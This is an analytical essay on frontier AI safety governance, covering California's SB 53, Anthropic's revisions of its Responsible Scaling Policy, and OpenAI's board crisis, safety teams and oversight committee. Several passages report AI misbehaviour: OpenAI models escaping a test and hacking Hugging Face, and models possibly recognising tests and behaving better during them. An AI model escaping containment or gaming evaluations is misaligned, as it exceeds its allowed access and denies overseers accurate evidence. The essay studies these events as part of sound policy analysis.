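Some evidence for this comes from inside companies. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people between February and July 2023 about ordinary harms. The interviewees worked on AI ethics at eight American companies, most of them makers of business software or social media. They had little authority over products, but they could sometimes get changes made by pointing out that regulation was coming. This worked poorly for problems unrelated to compliance or product quality.

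Safety frameworks quickly went from voluntary promises to legal requirements. In September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul summit, California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and review it every year. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's attorney general can sue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frameworks and incident reporting too, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* compares with California's. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they give regulators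 a framework that meets specified criteria.

The voluntary promises probably made these laws easier to pass, because a company can't easily call a duty impossible while claiming to fulfill it already. The laws also seem to have improved the promises. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including xAI and Meta, published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

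But California lets each company decide most of what its framework says. A company that writes "we will pause" can be fined for carrying on, a risk it mostly avoids by writing "we may consider pausing" instead. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation. Lawyers therefore have a reason to make frameworks vaguer. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. If the state can enforce only the compliance framework, the more ambitious promises remain voluntary. The European approach is less vulnerable to this problem because its criteria come from outside the company.

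The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is one two-millionth of the value of a company that investors might price at $2 trillion, so the law has to rely mainly on publicity and on employees who report violations. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects. He had earlier reported that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

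SB 53, California's AI safety law, faced its first serious challenge in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The law did not cover the incident, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

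OpenAI's request fits the strategic argument, since a company that fears careless rivals should want rules that bind them too. Its earlier opposition is harder to explain this way. The request may also have been meant to repair OpenAI's reputation, and it had little downside for the company unless the legislature acted on it.

The White House again relied on voluntary commitments in its September 2026 accord. Four of the leading companies weakened their pledges to pause in the same years that state legislators were making a less demanding promise, to publish a framework, compulsory. Anthropic's pledge to pause was the earliest and most detailed of the four.

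## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, before the promise had ever required it to stop training.

### How the first policy worked

The policy consisted of what Anthropic (2026) calls "if-then" commitments. If a model could do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not know what models several generations away could do.

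Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build a model before it could protect it, in words that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. For early warning, Anthropic tested its models every three months and whenever their effective compute, which combines computing power with training efficiency, had grown fourfold.

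Anthropic hoped that the threat of a delay would make its staff finish safeguards on time and that rivals would copy the policy. It also expected that when a model reached a threshold, the company would show governments the evidence and ask them to require safeguards from everyone.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, researchers at the institute GovAI, describes a narrow exception in the first version. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

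Staff presented the pledge as firm. When a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, one of its researchers, replied that the conditions were "very clear". He added that the company had promised to set the conditions for the next pause by the time it reached ASL-3.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

The next three versions kept the main promise but loosened the rules around it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated that commitment.

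In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had missed some requirements (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the old schedule had led to rushed work.

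NASA similarly adjusted its O-ring standards to fit how the shuttle was already performing. But Anthropic published its lapses and called them lapses, so its staff still noticed them. Anthropic also tightened some rules in the same version. It now had to argue that a model was safely short of a threshold, and it added a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research.

The exception became much wider from version 2.0 on. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and to press the American government to act.

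In March 2025, with version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Hubinger had cited a promise of this kind as proof that the policy was serious. It would have applied two months later, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The company said it made the change because dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels. The new version did describe some higher thresholds and give more detail on the safeguards they would require.

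In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using the model. Both changes are defensible, but Anthropic relaxed each requirement at about the time it had to meet it.

### What version 3.0 changed

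Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can dramatically accelerate AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that government-backed thieves are unlikely to steal the model, that even the developer's own chief executive could not use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model has no dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to keep and analyze records of all its critical development work, examine its models' behavior, and look for much stronger forms of security. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

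Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, so the change weakened only its promises about future safeguards. It replaced those promises with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades publicly and describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and any internal models that pose significant extra danger. In each report, it has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors.

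Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their findings.

The previous version also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. Anthropic had already done some of the work the old rule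 would have required, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it no longer had to make the full case.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and it gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

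Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches the threshold for automated research if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

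### Absolute and marginal risk

The old policy required Anthropic to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Under version 3.0, the company can also defend a decision by pointing to its marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what already exists.

Suppose five companies together create a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and if any one of them left, the risk would fall to 9.8 percent. Each can truthfully say it adds only 0.2 percentage points. Those shares total 1 point, so no company takes responsibility for the other 9. Yet if all five stopped and nobody replaced them, the entire risk would disappear. Their departures would remove an average of 2 points each, so the later ones would have to reduce the risk far more than the first.

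The 0.2-point figure is based on the assumption that the remaining companies would cause most of the same catastrophes anyway. If each company instead had an independent chance of about 2.1 percent of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would still be 10 percent, but one company's exit would lower it to 8.1 percent, a reduction almost ten times as large. Anthropic would have to know what its rivals would do without it to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

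A small share of the risk can also be an enormous harm. If the catastrophe were human extinction, 0.2 percentage points of risk would amount to about 16 million expected deaths.

Anthropic put some limits on its use of the argument. If it thinks the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies continuing partly by its own small share of that risk, it has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. It also has to explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. These rules make the argument harder to use casually, but nobody outside Anthropic's own governance can reject it.

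### When Anthropic says it would still delay

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic described three situations in which its competitors' conduct would change its own.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
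| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These commitments make Anthropic's version of the strategic argument easier to test. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because of Germany, but they had not committed to stopping if Germany gave up. Anthropic has said in advance what its rivals would have to do for it to slow down, so outsiders can check whether it follows through.

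But the appendix does not cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. If four rivals were near this level of capability, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of being able to show that it had contained the risk, the chance that all four could do so would be 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. In the other 59 percent of cases, at least one careless rival would release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Anthropic itself also judges the evidence, as OpenAI did under its promise to assist a safer rival.

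### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic says it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time the studies end.

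Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. A single company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models need. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which says that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies.

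These difficulties justify dropping the pledge only if waiting would make the world more dangerous. Otherwise, Anthropic could have waited when it could not tell whether a model was dangerous or could not protect it, as the 2023 policy intended. Anthropic argues that waiting would increase the danger, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet in version 3.0 Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

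Anthropic also argued, according to Williams and Freund, that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could bring enormous costs or even a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather it withdrew the promise openly than kept it and used the exception. Still, they think a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger that could have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would not have the same effect. A calculation of marginal risk can easily leave out this benefit of pausing.

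They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's policy will now weaken their own. Amodei's account of Anthropic's influence makes this more plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Rivals that respond to Anthropic's practices in this way probably also notice when it lowers its standards.

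Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it broke the promise, but he complains that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Odysseus had his crew tie him to a mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. When Anthropic dropped the pledge, Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

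Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, acknowledged that the policy had also played some role in recruiting people who worried about safety. He said that he and many colleagues had made the policy sound much more ironclad than they should have.

A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, since a company needs no promise to do what already suits it. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable, and he did not want Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would, but he thought people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz adds that the episode makes future agreements harder, because companies that want to slow down together have to trust one another.

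### What Anthropic has done since

In April 2026, soon after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking. Only selected organizations got the model, which they used to secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That month the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

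The Responsible Scaling Policy probably had little to do with this restraint. Anthropic had never set a formal threshold for hacking, and according to Williams and Freund, it removed the policy's references to hacking in version 3.0. The company still held back a valuable product because of that danger, which is good evidence that its leaders will sometimes put safety ahead of sales, and that they decide case by case.

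Anthropic has also met some of its voluntary goals. One was to become better at finding "jailbreaks" (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) than the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But the company set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

The risk reports include arguments as well as test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The report bases this conclusion on four lines of evidence, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on its own. Combining them to reach a stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four are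 independent, but less so if one problem could undermine several of them, for example if models recognize tests and behave better during them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined a private version of the report and other confidential data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but calls it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic apparently arranged this review before its policy required one. However, METR published it on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is a long delay if AI is speeding up its own development.

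Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, as Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

The disclosure supports the argument that the old policy discouraged admissions, since Anthropic made this one less than nine months after it stopped tying thresholds to a pause. But Anthropic may also have disclosed the risk to protect itself, because investors can sue a company that hides a known risk. The admission did not oblige it to stop, whereas under the 2025 policy a similar capability would have required stronger safeguards first.

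On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model from November to January. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models, as Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls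 for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Amodei presented these steps as voluntary, and the appendix on competitors does not seem to have required them. He wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence of a lasting lead. The delay shows that Anthropic will slow down somewhat on its own, although it had argued in February that one company's pause could make the world less safe. The delay is consistent with that argument if six weeks is too short for a company to lose its place at the frontier.

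It is unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that the company's shares jumped on the news, and the announcement came while the AI safety community was increasingly critical of the company. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. A six-week delay with a rising share price probably does not meet those conditions.

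### Drift, decoupling or choice

The exception seems to have widened through drift. In 2023 Anthropic would loosen its safeguards in response to a rival only in an emergency. In 2024 it could do so whenever a rival lacked equivalent protection, and by 2026 its stronger safeguards depended on rivals from the start. Each change made the next one smaller. Chris Painter of METR worries that version 3.0 will make drift easier. He told Time that without thresholds that can halt development, there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

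The people involved in withdrawing the pledge itself knew what they were giving up, so drift does not explain that decision. Anthropic called version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and published its reasons. Thomas wrote that he had felt "something like mourning" for the spirit of the original.

The ASL-3 safeguards are good evidence against policy-practice decoupling. Anthropic built filters to block dangerous requests about weapons because its policy required them, and it activated them without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. The gap between its words and its intentions was wider for later levels. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Four months later, version 2.2 still began with the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The discussions don't show that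 Anthropic had already decided to change the policy, but Thomas had long thought a unilateral pause relatively unlikely, and outsiders reading the policy would not have known that employees had such doubts.

The decision of February 2026 was mainly an open strategic choice. Self-interest may also have played a part, because a pause would have threatened Anthropic's revenue as well as its influence. The choice also reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic had to have adequate safeguards before it could continue, whereas in November 2026 Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar reversal the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that the boosters would fail.

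Anthropic has promised that if it gains a clear lead over its competitors before it can show that a highly capable model is safe, it will delay until it can. This commitment could eventually help observers tell whether the company is acting from strategy or self-interest, because a company that mainly wants money or control would have a strong reason to decide that its lead was not clear enough.

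## OpenAI's board and safety teams

OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit board in charge of the company. Its directors owed their duty to the mission of safe AI that benefits everyone, not to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive. This was potentially a stronger check than a written pledge like Anthropic's, because the directors could enforce the mission. But they relied on the executives they were supposed to oversee for most of their information.

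Safety information can fail to reach a board because of structural secrecy, which nobody intends, because an executive deliberately withholds it, or because a contract forbids the people who have it from speaking. Clearer reporting lines might fix structural secrecy, but they would neither stop an executive from misleading the board nor release a former employee from a contract.

### What the directors say they did not know

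In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The outside directors were the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

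According to Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote a biography of Altman, he told the directors in late 2022 that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three disputed features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that the outside directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

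Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

The ChatGPT launch is weak evidence of deliberate withholding. Few people at OpenAI expected it to matter much, and staff may not think to tell the board about a release they consider minor. The India test also looks more like structural secrecy, since a partner skipped a step and nobody passed the news upward. The GPT-4 approvals are harder to explain this way. If Hagey's account is right, Altman either misled the directors or did not know which features had passed review. But the charge that he misled them comes mainly from people who voted to remove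 him.

### The dismissal and return of Altman

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified in 2025 that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked it with the other people involved. He hid the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to shut down the discussion.

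On 17 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples, even to the staff. According to Hagey, they withheld examples partly to protect Murati. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

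Three days later Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and promised to match their pay. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who now regretted his vote, also signed. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

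The employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. But they also did not know what Altman was supposed to have done, so it is unclear from their letter how much the money mattered. Microsoft's offer made their threat credible because they could leave without giving up their pay. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff.

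The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. The firm concluded that the previous directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

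OpenAI has cited this conclusion against Toner, but the two accounts are compatible. She mainly complained that the board could not believe what Altman told it, which would be a breakdown of trust even if every product was safe. The published summary also did not cover whether Altman had given accurate answers about safety approvals. Altman conceded only that he should have handled a dispute with one director "with more grace and care".

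### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date". That amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI added more computing power. If the total tripled every year, the team's share would be 6.7 percent after one year and 0.7 percent after three.

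In May 2024 about half a dozen people told Fortune that the Superalignment team's computing budget had never come close to the promised amount, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike had resigned the week before, and OpenAI soon dissolved the team. Sutskever did not publicly criticize the company when he left, but Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman answered that Leike was right that the company had "a lot more to do".

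All the evidence that OpenAI broke the promise comes from the team's side, but it is fairly strong. Leike spoke under his own name and knew what his team had received, and Altman did not contradict him. If the reports are accurate, this was decoupling rather than structural secrecy, because whoever turned down the requests knew the team needed more.

Several U.S. senators wrote to OpenAI that summer to ask how it was meeting its safety commitments. Altman then said the company would give at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The new wording made the promise easier to keep, since ordinary work such as filtering harmful answers could now count toward it.

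In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI that spring, estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working there on long-term AI risks had left. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on anyone trying to publish research about those risks, and that communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, OpenAI was deliberately withholding safety information from the public, but this is one former employee's account. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

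### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the clause allowing it, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI such powers and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading every page, but that could explain only why he did not stop the practice, since someone at OpenAI wrote the terms and used them to pressure departing employees. Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI released most former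 employees from the promise and dropped the threat to their shares.

Unlike deliberate withholding, the contracts did not require anyone to choose a particular fact to hide. They discouraged all criticism in advance, including criticism of problems nobody had discovered yet. They also left outsiders unable to tell whether a former employee had said nothing because he was satisfied or because speaking might cost him his savings.

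In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many AI risks did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism of risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to allow open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI said that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

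Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher and former colleague of one signatory, had sent directors a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, officially for leaking information in a planning document he had shared with outside researchers. He says a manager told him that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. If he is right, the company punished an employee for giving its board safety information, which would be much closer to deliberate withholding than to structural secrecy.

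### The safety teams in 2026

OpenAI kept reorganizing its safety staff. In 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry to other work from his role leading the Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). In July 2026 the company merged safety into its research division when its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026).

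In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

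The two sides agree that different people now lead work on different risks, and mainly disagree about whether those people are still a team. The change could create structural secrecy, because a pattern that spans hacking and self-improvement may look minor to each specialist. Jain can prevent this if she gets enough detail from all of them. Specialists who sit with the engineers may also notice problems sooner than a separate team would. OpenAI could still act on a warning after the reorganization. In August, it slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability.

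At the start of October OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach in July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the breach from outside. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, as Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

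OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave no details but said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they had followed the company's norms and that its policies for the investigation were "being developed in real time". Without the details, an outsider cannot tell who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, and a safety researcher can mishandle them. But employees who do not know why their colleagues lost their jobs may stop talking to outside experts even when OpenAI's rules allow it. This could limit what the public learns much as a contract restricting employees' speech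 would.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October, writing that the company's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's method of releasing products, finding problems and improving its safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He thought these failures would grow as the models became more capable, and he wanted AI companies to take the kind of care taken at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

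Robinson's account is evidence of production pressure more than of secrecy. He knew the risks well, since he had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to the paraphrase in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he wrote that people were too busy sprinting to consider major changes. He also said he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing a reactor from melting down. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he called his colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". Vaughan described NASA's engineers in much the same way.

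After three and a half years, Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. With such high turnover, a company can easily forget why it adopted a precaution, even if nobody hides the reason.

### What the present board can stop

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the board. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. It also became more independent and gained the power to delay releases.

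In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before allowing the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors deciding safety and security questions must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.

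| Power | Who holds it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | The foundation's board | Almost the same people sit on both boards |
| Approve the company's actions on safety and security | The committee | OpenAI has not published the contract that defines these actions |
| Require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards | The committee | Its part-time members have to learn of the danger in time |
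| Attend the company's board meetings and receive its information | The committee's chair | Management prepares much of the information |

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial has since provided a little evidence. He said his committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no pushback, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. But he was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models he meant or how long they were delayed. Delaying one model is also much easier than dismissing a chief executive, because it gives the staff far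 less reason to revolt.

The power to halt a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during tests before release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it might have stopped those tests if it had known enough about the earlier warning signs. In a letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had told the committee about the breaches, and whether the company had ever rejected its recommendations. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff, so it may depend on the company's employees for information and analysis, as NASA's safety officials depended on the shuttle's engineers.

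On 9 September 2026 the committee gained a member with much more expertise, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. So at least one person with power over OpenAI's releases clearly sees the danger. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk, which is a version of the strategic argument.

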